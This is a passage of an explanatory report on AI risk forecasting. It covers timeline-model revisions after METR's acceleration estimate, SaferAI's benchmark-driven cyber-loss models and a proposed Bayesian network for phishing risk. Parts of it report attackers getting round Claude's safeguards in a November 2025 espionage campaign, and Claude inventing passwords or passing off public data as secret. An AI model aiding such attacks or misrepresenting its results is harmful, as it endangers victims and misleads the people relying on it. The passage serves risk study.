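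Part of the change came from fixing a coding error. To interpolate the extra speed that AI gives to research, the old code should have subtracted 1 from the speed multiplier and added it back afterwards. It did neither, so halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5 it used 3.06 instead of 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error shifted the median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months. Most of the delay between the two published dates came from correcting and rebuilding the model, though someone who saw only the dates might have concluded that AI progress had slowed dramatically.

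The new model remained sensitive to the old dispute over whether time horizons grow superexponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with eight. Changing the one parameter that governs superexponential growth could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's forecasters, found that assuming a purely exponential trend delayed his own date by five years, to 2034.

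### New data in 2026

The April revision was based much more directly on new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and switched to METR's revised task suite. Kokotajlo shortened the median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5.

They had the same data, so the half-month difference between them reflects judgement. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project suggests that Kokotajlo thinks the trend is less likely to slow again. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On an exponential trend, this removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. Forecasters can use METR's measurements to revise the doubling time, but the measurements do not show what horizon would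 be enough to automate coding.

That weakness was one reason for the next revision. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A factor of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the excess over 1:

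months needed = doubling time × log₂((required factor − 1) / (current factor − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current factor of 2, a required factor of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The factor's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

The doubling time is again partly a judgement. In surveys, Anthropic's employees reported a factor of 1.25 and, seven months later, a factor of 4. That implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong system. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. With 3.5 months, the same formula gives late 2027.

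Each forecaster also decided how much weight to give each of the three methods. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the methods gave him nearly the same date. However, he had guessed the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead reweighted the simulated runs to match his own overall forecast for the automated coder. This resembles the likelihood weighting that makes a simulation Bayesian, but his weights came from his opinion about the output instead of the probability of an observation.

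The project also checks the original scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. Kokotajlo reasoned that a 75 percent pace would mean an automated coder in mid-2027, and he moved his forecast earlier by one month. The comparison was useful to him because the scenario had made specific predictions in advance, but he used his own judgment to decide how much weight to give it.

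### METR's findings at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. The index was growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

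*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's different analyses of the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

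The AI Futures Project published its latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), five days after METR's report. The update estimates that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. (Attributing 80 percent of METR's 0.9 increase to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) Even the most aggressive of the project's August simulations, Kokotajlo's, gave a probability below 4 percent to an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 by November.

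They then kept only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. This is logic sampling, which conditions the model on that estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.

The observation also changed the model's estimate of current AI capabilities. In most of the remaining runs, AI systems have better research taste in September 2026, and in the middle case it is about as good as a median human researcher's. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most of the runs selected on the November figure alone.

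### How much should one estimate count?

Keeping only the matching runs treats 1.7 as a known fact, although METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 or 3. The effect of that uncertainty is easiest to see with invented likelihoods. Suppose METR would report such a large acceleration with probability 0.8 if AI's true contribution were at least 1.7, and with probability 0.1 if it were smaller. Starting from 4 percent, the probability of a contribution that large rises to

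0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

so three quarters of the probability would stay with runs that the filter discards. On the other hand, a forecaster could reasonably distrust the 4 percent, since it came from a model with a history of errors. Starting from 20 percent, the same report raises the probability to 67 percent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reasons their model had missed the acceleration, but reached no strong conclusions.

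The forecasters also ran simpler extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these draw on the same recent acceleration or on Anthropic's own figures, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. The forecasters combined all these results by judgement and concluded that the milestone will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They name METR's report as the biggest single influence on this view.

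The 80 percent share is the figure most open to dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so its acceleration could be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. If AI caused only 20 percent of the increase, the runs would have to match about 1.2 instead of 1.7, which would be much less surprising. Both explanations predict faster progress at Anthropic now, so that observation alone cannot distinguish them. A further acceleration in 2027 would be better evidence for AI-driven research, because a one-off gain should not keep growing.

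Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thinks many people should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. This is a fair warning against assuming that forecasts are revised as soon as the evidence appears.

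Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmark trends describe real work at all. At 80 percent success, extrapolated METR horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months per doubling. Lifland had allowed for such a gap in 2025 when he raised his requirement from six months to ten years, a factor of 20. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which a fixed allowance cannot correct for.

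Better measurements may be hard to get. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The newer inputs, such as employees' estimates of their own productivity, are easier to collect but more subjective.

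The November revision came out twelve days before OpenAI released figures on pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. METR calculated from those figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The project does not seem to have published another revision since. The new figures would probably support early dates, though a faster fall in loss does not by itself show how much of the progress AI caused.

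### The five questions

Evidence enters the AI Futures Model mainly through its parameters for the growth of time horizons, coding speed and revenue. Since November 2026, evidence has also entered through one of the model's outputs, the pace of progress.

Until then the forecasters refitted trends and chose new parameters by judgement, without stating a likelihood. The November filter implies one, since it keeps the runs that match METR's estimate and discards the rest. The forecasters could improve on this by using METR's published uncertainty to weight each run by the probability of METR's estimate given the acceleration in that run. A run at 1.5 would then count for less than one at 1.7 but would not be discarded.

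The model does not include harms, so an incident could change it only by providing evidence about capabilities or the pace of research. It can still be used to infer causes from effects. For example, the observed acceleration raised its estimate of AI's current research taste.

The team changes the model's structure by hand, often after outside criticism or the discovery of an error. In April 2026 it planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, and it has roughly done so, so the model gets the regular maintenance that the MTAIR map lacked.

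The output has changed after new evidence, and this can be checked in the November case because the earlier forecast, the evidence and the revised forecast are all available. In August, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. METR then reported the acceleration, and he now thinks 2027 is likely. Another analyst could repeat the filtering of the runs, but not the judgement that turned a median of February 2027 into the final forecast.

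## SaferAI's cyber-attack models driven by benchmark scores

The AI Futures Project's simulations forecast what AI systems will be able to do, but they don't include victims or losses. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has built models that do. They use an AI system's results on two hacking benchmarks to estimate how much money attackers using the system would cost their victims in a year.

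SaferAI published the models in December 2025 with two companion papers, a review of risk modeling by Touzet and colleagues and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025). The second paper describes the method in six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the factors for the case without AI, choose key risk indicators such as benchmarks, ask experts how the factors would change with the indicators, and combine the answers by simulation. SaferAI expects its first numbers to be wrong and hopes they will be corrected gradually, as nuclear risk models were after 1975.

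### Nine scenarios

SaferAI could not model every kind of attack, so it chose nine combinations of attacker, target and method. It favoured attacks that have been common and left out those where it expected AI to make little difference. It grades attackers from OC1 (a hobbyist) to OC5 (a top-priority operation by a leading state), using a scale from the research organisation RAND.

| Attacker | Scenario | Estimated effect of late-2025 AI on yearly losses |
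|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur gets into a company's email by phishing and redirects an invoice payment | Rise, the largest of the nine |
| OC2 | One to three people buy stolen passwords, copy data and demand money | Rise |
| OC2 | One to three people steal passwords by phishing and sell them | Rise |
| OC3 | A crime syndicate of about ten people floods a company's online services until they fail | Rise |
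| OC3 | A syndicate steals and encrypts a small company's data for ransom | Rise |
| OC3 | A syndicate does the same to a large company | Fall |
| OC4 | A highly capable, typically state-backed group cuts the power at a regional electricity company | Rise |
| OC4 | A similar group cuts the power at a major electricity company | Rise |
| OC5 | A leading state's cyber unit steals designs from an aerospace contractor | Fall |

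Each model calculates the expected yearly loss as a product:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

### The baseline without AI

The modellers first estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. For ransomware against small companies, they start with about 700 affiliates, the people and groups who rent ransomware from its developers. They assume that 200 of these are syndicates of the right size, that 40 percent of the syndicates attack small companies, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through a flaw in the victim's software. That leaves about ten syndicates, with a range from 1 to 40. The figure for syndicates that both steal and encrypt data was only the most usable of several conflicting ones.

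Each syndicate makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Hardly anyone publishes figures on failed attacks, so the modellers worked this out from the hours an attack takes and the number of known successes.

SaferAI breaks the attack itself into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", or aims an attacker may pursue. SaferAI keeps a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. In the ransomware model, the baseline probabilities are 60 percent for getting into the network, 50 percent for running malicious code, 70 percent for gaining administrator rights, 65 percent for spreading to other machines, and 80 percent for encrypting the data. After that, about 30 percent of victims pay.

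### From a score to a loss

SaferAI multiplies the steps together:

P(s) = ∏ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

Here s is a successful attack, sᵢ is success at step i, and B is the benchmark result of the AI system the attackers use. Each probability assumes success at the previous step. Conditioning on that step alone is enough if an attacker reaches a step only after passing all the earlier ones.

The next table shows how a higher B raises the expected loss. The first column uses SaferAI's most likely baseline values, except that the damage of $300,000 per successful attack is invented. All the figures in the second column are invented.

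| Factor | Without AI | With a high-scoring AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Running code | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Spreading | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Encrypting | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.109 | 0.187 |
| Syndicates | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per syndicate | 200 | 250 |
| Successful attacks per year | 218 | 562 |
| Expected yearly loss | $66 million | $169 million |

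The loss rises 2.6-fold because the improvements multiply, even though no step improves by more than ten percentage points. SaferAI calculates each factor's share of the increase from the logarithm of the ratio by which that factor changed. Here, better odds of success account for 57 percent of the increase and the larger number of attacks for 43 percent.

### Two benchmarks as key risk indicators

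SaferAI examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. It wanted realistic benchmarks that AI systems had not yet mastered and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or cracks a code to find a hidden text. Its tasks can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench asks AI systems to detect, exploit or patch real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. SaferAI uses the Detect results because it considers detection the hardest and most relevant of the three tasks.

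The choice of mode matters a great deal. In *BountyBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best agents scored 12.5 percent on Detect, 67.5 percent on Exploit and 90 percent on Patch. Exploit is arguably the better guide to the ransomware scenario, because that scenario assumes that attackers use flaws that are already public.

B in the formula is the hardest task that an AI system can solve, not a percentage. BountyBench has no natural order of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. In late 2025, the best agent SaferAI knew of had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. The agent had actually failed twelve of those fourteen tasks and solved three harder ones.

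The human experts considered only five tasks from each benchmark, so SaferAI rounded the agent's level again, to one of those five. It chose a task called librechat, whose rank it gives as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is right, SaferAI's rule would have selected a task ranked 3 instead, and the estimated risk would have been lower.

### Asking nine experts

A benchmark score alone does not show how often a ransomware syndicate would succeed, so SaferAI needed experts to estimate the relationship. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each benchmark task, they imagined attackers with an AI system able to solve that task and every easier one. They gave a best guess for the factor, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The ransomware model has ten factors, so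 each expert made 50 such estimates. After the first round, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop and then answered again.

The numbers depend on what they assumed about attackers and AI systems. Some thought the main obstacle for new ransomware gangs was trust, since the ransomware operation LockBit had asked its affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code. Some thought an AI system capable of long trial and error would be very good at spreading through a network, while others thought this would set off alarms. They disagreed especially about whether a system that is good at hacking would also be good at getting victims to pay.

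One expert gave the same answer for all five tasks on one factor, so in that expert's view a better benchmark score would not change the factor. Another expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline.

This single scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight, SaferAI relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Sampling one expert at a time

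SaferAI fits a distribution to each answer. Probabilities get a beta distribution. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a PERT distribution, a stretched form of the beta with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Each Monte Carlo run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Unlike Bates's simulation, which mixed different people's answers, this preserves pessimists' tendency to be pessimistic about every factor. The draws from one expert's distributions are still independent, so the simulation cannot represent an expert who thinks attacks will become more frequent only if they also become more profitable.

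### What the models estimate

AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. In the scenario with purchased passwords, the expected loss rose because the number of attacks grew, not because attacks were more likely to succeed. In the scenario with ransomware against large companies, the probability of success rose but the expected loss fell, partly because the language model estimated that AI tools would reduce the size of the ransom.

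SaferAI also estimated the losses if attackers had an AI system that could solve the hardest selected tasks on both benchmarks. At this "saturated" level, the estimates were higher and, in almost every scenario, more uncertain. The added uncertainty is reasonable, since the experts had seen what current systems could do but had to guess what stronger ones would make possible. SaferAI calls all of these results illustrative and advises against basing decisions directly on them.

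The human experts' estimates also show that risk depends much more on BountyBench than on Cybench. SaferAI suggests that BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic, so an expert can infer more about real attacks from success on them.

### Language models as estimators

SaferAI gave Claude five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and asked each the same kind of questions. For the one scenario that humans also estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was larger than Claude's, in places more than ten times as large. The other eight models may therefore understate the risk.

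Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They also found good agreement with the human estimates on probabilities and worse agreement on counts. One gap came from the wording of a question. The briefing listed a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. In each panel, four of the five members started from the product, $165,000, although the question was about the payment alone. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6 percent of the human median at every level of AI capability.

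Human panels are also a fairly loose standard. Lorenz and Fritz report that in an earlier SaferAI study of malware development, two panels of experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.

The estimated falls in risk may be partly an artefact of the ranges Claude gave, which SaferAI noticed were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges. For example, the baseline number of syndicates is 10, with a range from 1 to 40. If those limits are treated as the lowest and highest possible values, the PERT mean is (1 + 40 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. If an estimator keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10. The expected loss would then fall by 26 percent, although the estimator does not think that AI has changed the most likely number. If two factors changed in this way, the loss would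 fall by 45 percent.

### What a new benchmark score changes

To update a model, a user fixes its two benchmark nodes at a new AI system's results and runs the simulation again. The experts have already said what each result would mean, so nobody needs to consult them again, and two users with the same scores should get the same answer. Users can't update any of the models in the earlier sections with a test result in this way.

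The estimates change in coarse steps, though, because the human experts considered only the Cybench tasks ranked 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 tasks, which SaferAI rounded down to 11. The estimate would have been the same for any score from 11 to 23 and would have changed at 24.

With Claude's estimates, a better benchmark score can lower the modeled risk. Claude sometimes predicted that an AI system would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that the system could also solve all the easier ones. These predictions may reflect how relevant each task was to the attack, or a difficulty ranking that differs from SaferAI's.

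Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, is no longer informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55 percent of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from 2026, solved all of the tasks in Anthropic's version. Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in its documentation for Opus 4.6, according to AI World. A user would now set the Cybench node to its highest level and could never raise it further. Cybench also no longer meets SaferAI's requirement that an indicator be unsaturated.

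Nobody seems to have published a BountyBench Detect score above the 12.5 percent from May 2025, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench*, a database of results, lists only ten agents, the same number the original paper tested. Current systems would very probably do much better if tested. If one of them solved 24 of the 47 tasks with an average rank of 24, the ranks would add up to 576. SaferAI's rule would put it at level 33, which rounds down to a task ranked 31, and the estimated loss would rise considerably. Until someone runs the test, the more influential of the two inputs is more than a year out of date.

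Once both benchmarks are saturated, the estimate stays the same however much AI improves. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview already get the same result on Cybench. Yet Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could identify and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and described this as a substantial leap. SaferAI would need harder indicators and new expert estimates for them.

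SaferAI's first candidate is the cyber range, a simulated network that an AI system has to attack from start to finish. Cyber ranges may not stay useful for long either. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed every range at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Even a perfect benchmark would measure only what an AI system can do, and the models assume that attackers can use all of its capabilities. If a developer tested a powerful system but did not release it, entering its score would raise the estimated losses even though no criminal could use the system. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the probability that attackers get access, which it left out because safeguards were still easy enough to get around.

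### Why an observed attack changes nothing

If a syndicate used AI to hold a small company to ransom, and the police confirmed every detail, the estimates from SaferAI's models would not change. SaferAI uses forward sampling from the benchmark nodes, and there is no node where anyone could enter the attack. SaferAI acknowledges that its network cannot support arbitrary inference, such as calculating the probability of success at one step given success at another.

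If nobody knew which AI system the attackers had, a user could get a little more out of the model by letting the benchmark node hold several possibilities and using P(s | B) as a likelihood. With the invented figures above, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.109 without AI and 0.187 with a strong system, so a success would favour the strong system over no AI by 1.7 to 1. This would be of limited use, because it would update the estimate of which AI the attackers have but not the experts' guesses about how much AI helps, which are far more doubtful.

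To test those guesses, a modeller would need to compare the number of attacks that each run predicts with the number that really occurred. Most victims say nothing in public, so the comparison needs a reporting rate r, the share of successful attacks that become known. If a run predicts λ successful attacks a year, and attacks happen independently, the probability of k reports is

P(k | λ, r) = e^(−rλ) (rλ)ᵏ / k!

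This is the likelihood that the models lack, and each run could be weighted by it.

Suppose that half the runs predict 218 successful attacks a year and the other half predict 562, as in the table. If one attack in ten becomes known, the first group predicts about 22 reports a year and the second about 56. If 56 reports arrive, nearly all the weight goes to the second group. But if the reporting rate is equally likely to be 10 or 26 percent, 56 reports no longer favor the second group, because 218 attacks reported at 26 percent would also produce about 57 reports. Each group then keeps half the weight.

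A single attack would tell the modeller almost nothing in either case, because both groups of runs predict hundreds of them.

Murray and colleagues propose a rougher check. If a model predicts that damage will grow tenfold and yearly statistics show no change, the modellers should review the model. They rightly point out that failures are easier to notice when predictions are numerical than when they use words such as "significantly". They concede that there is little data on harm linked to AI. They also do not say how large a discrepancy should trigger a review, and the 2.6-fold increase in the example would be harder to check than a tenfold one.

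### The espionage campaign of November 2025

SaferAI's espionage model predicts that AI of late 2025 reduces the expected loss. The language model's stated reason was that current tools would hinder such skilled attackers and might mislead them. In November 2025, shortly before SaferAI published this estimate, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

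The report is partly consistent with the language model's reasoning about friction, even though it looks like a refutation. Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

The campaign also differs from the scenario, in which a state's best unit uses malware that keeps rewriting itself to steal from an aerospace contractor. The model predicts a lower average loss with AI than without it, not that states will avoid AI or that espionage will stop. Judging that prediction would require knowing how many of the thirty organisations the same group could have broken into by its usual methods, and what the stolen data was worth. Anthropic can observe only the campaigns that use its own systems and that it detects.

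The report is still some evidence that AI helps elite spies. Suppose the probability that such a campaign would come to light by late 2025 is 0.9 if AI helps them and 0.5 if it hinders them, since some would try it anyway. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should then put the chance that AI helps at 64 percent. These likelihoods are invented, and a reader who thinks states would quickly abandon an unhelpful tool would replace the 0.5 with a lower number and update further.

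SaferAI cites Anthropic's report on the campaign as evidence that attackers can get past safeguards, but does not discuss what the campaign means for its espionage estimate. The possible artefact in the language model's ranges is a better reason to doubt that estimate than the campaign is.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

When SaferAI presented its models on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether all this detail improves the answer. The reader suggested showing cybersecurity experts a new AI system, with everything known about its abilities, and asking them to estimate the yearly damage. The reader thought benchmark scores give little idea of what a system like Mythos Preview could do.

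The reader worried mainly about what the multiplication leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, many more people may attempt them. If losses mount, companies will improve their defences, and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. An expert who estimates the total can take this into account, while SaferAI's models keep defences fixed and treat the factors as independent.

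SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier. When it asks broad ones, they often picture different situations, so their answers differ for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but was unsure whether this applies to models like its own. It also wants to know which steps of an attack contribute most to the risk, which a single total would not show, so that defenders can decide where to spend money.

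The reader was not persuaded that easier agreement is a good sign. If experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, they disagree about how to combine the parts, and the modellers have settled that for them by choosing a formula. SaferAI agreed that treating attackers and defenders as fixed is probably its biggest weakness, but doubted that experts could work out in their heads how the two sides would react. It could add links between factors, but experts would then have to guess more numbers.

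The reader's objection seems stronger for predicting total harm than for updating. Leaving out a reaction by defenders could change the result by more than all the careful estimates of single steps. The detailed models are easier to update, because someone who learns that fewer victims now pay ransoms can change that one number and leave the rest alone. If experts had estimated the harm directly, that person could only ask them again.

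However, that is true only if nobody planned ahead. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts directly about damage from worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, first under current conditions and then assuming a particular AI capability was widely available. With the capability, their median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median expected damage rose two- to fivefold. These experts said in advance how much one finding should change the total, without estimating any steps. The sample was small and the estimates are very uncertain.

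SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find unrealistic parts of its models. So far it has lacked the time and money.

### Developments in 2026

When SaferAI presented the models on LessWrong, it promised to release all nine in full within months. It does not seem to have published revised estimates or results with 2026 benchmark scores since then. At the time of the post, it had not tested the models against real incidents and was looking for partners with suitable data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites one possible source, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that classifies more than 1,400 AI incidents. A list of reported incidents leaves out unreported incidents and failed attempts, so it would not provide the reporting rate.

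Besides cyber ranges, SaferAI is working on using incident trackers and transcripts of AI systems at work as indicators. Such public evidence can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed to GPT-5.5, which performs about as well as Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks. SaferAI's models would assign much the same risk to two systems with such similar scores, regardless of what happened after their release.

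Repeating an elicitation, at least, has become easy. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of rising sea levels with GPT-5.1 and added measurements from after the original study. The median estimates fell by 11 to 28 percent. SaferAI could similarly rerun its language-model panels after every important incident. It would have to use the same language model each time, because otherwise a change in the estimates might come from the new model rather than the new evidence. In the ransomware study, the choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of persona. Even with the same model, nobody would have stated in advance how much the incident should count.

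### The five questions

Evidence enters SaferAI's models at the two benchmark nodes. Users can also change a baseline figure by hand, for instance when new statistics on ransom payments appear.

The experts' answers determine how each benchmark score translates into a risk estimate. They do not include the probability of seeing a given number of incidents, and there is no estimate of how many attacks go unreported.

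The simulation only runs forward, so observed harm cannot change the estimates of its causes. Weighting each run by the likelihood of the observed harm would solve this, but that likelihood is still missing. Jackson and colleagues also propose Bayesian networks for cyber risk, with phishing as a case study.

People can change the structure of the models, and SaferAI expects that it will have to adapt some models and replace others because criminals change their methods quickly. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now it increasingly just steals it. SaferAI has no fixed procedure for deciding when to adapt or replace a model.

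SaferAI has not yet updated its published estimates with new evidence. Its estimates for no AI, late-2025 AI and saturated benchmarks all come from the same round of answers, so they don't show a change over time. Anyone with the full ransomware model could enter today's Cybench results and compare the new estimated loss with the old one, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

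## Berkeley's proposed Bayesian network for AI-enabled phishing

SaferAI's models estimate how much money victims would lose to AI-assisted attackers, but people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Many AI developers have published safety policies in which they promise extra safeguards if the danger passes a set threshold. In a January 2026 white paper for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network that would update the probability of crossing such a threshold as evidence comes in. Their example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords or money.

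### The trouble with verbal thresholds

Most developers express their cyber thresholds in words. Microsoft's, for example, depends on whether a system gives "meaningful uplift" to attackers with low to medium skills. Jackson and colleagues object that readers can interpret such words as they like. They also object to yes-or-no cut-offs, under which a system just below the line counts as safe.

The baseline is another problem, because many developers compare a new system with existing ones. Jackson and colleagues fear that this gradually makes intolerable risks seem normal. If each of ten successive systems made attackers 10 percent more effective than the last, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would make attackers 2.6 times as effective.

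A few developers have used numbers in their thresholds. Magic's includes a tenfold fall in the cost to an expert attacker of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks but later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Such thresholds are easier to check, but they still leave out how many people would attack and how well the victims would defend themselves.

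### From a sentence to a graph

Jackson and colleagues start with their own sample threshold, which a system crosses if its knowledge, tool use and accessibility change attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or if the threat landscape shifts rapidly or dramatically. They concede that this wording still has some of the faults they criticise. They aim to make it precise by breaking it into measurable variables.

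The Berkeley researchers first divide attackers' methods into six areas: finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits, stealing credentials, reconnaissance, improving code and processes, and social engineering, which means manipulating people through methods such as phishing and deepfakes. The nodes for phishing include how credible the lure is, how well the AI writes, who the attacker is, what share of messages defenders detect, and how quickly defenders adapt.

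Another node, the increase in phishing volume due to AI, has four possible states. Jackson and colleagues suggest that its probabilities could depend on the availability of AI tools with offensive capabilities and on the effectiveness of phishing detection. If each of these parent nodes had three states, the node's probability table would have nine rows. Each row needs only three probabilities, because the four must sum to one, so 27 numbers would have to come from experts or data.

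The direction of the arrows is also hard to choose. Better detection may discourage attackers, but more phishing also pushes companies to improve their detection, and a Bayesian network can't contain a loop. Modellers usually solve this by giving each variable a separate node for each period, so that this quarter's phishing volume can affect next quarter's detection, but each added period makes the network larger.

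The final outcome in the illustrative phishing network is whether an employee opens a malicious email, which falls far short of the sample threshold. An opened email may cause the company no loss, and the threshold also concerns how easily victims recover. A full network would need nodes for these later stages and for the other five areas. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the threshold node could have states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". They consider what counts as intolerable risk a question for society that statistics cannot answer. If the network gave "Intolerable" a probability of 5 percent, someone would still have to decide whether that was enough to stop a release.

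### A design without the numbers

The white paper offers a design that nobody could yet use to calculate the risk from a particular AI system. Jackson and colleagues built some small "toy" networks during their research. They found plenty of information in industry, government and academic reports, but concluded that extracting and combining it would take much more work. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), published a month earlier, already included estimates for nine attack scenarios.

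The node for the detection rate shows why the numbers are hard to obtain. Jackson and colleagues cite a test by Heiding and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. That figure would be too high for the network, because many companies don't use such a detector. If 30 percent of companies had one that caught 97 percent of messages, and the others caught 70 percent, the average would be about 78 percent. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller needs to know what a defence costs and how likely companies are to use it properly, and that no standard method exists for converting evaluation results into probabilities.

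### Weighing experts against data

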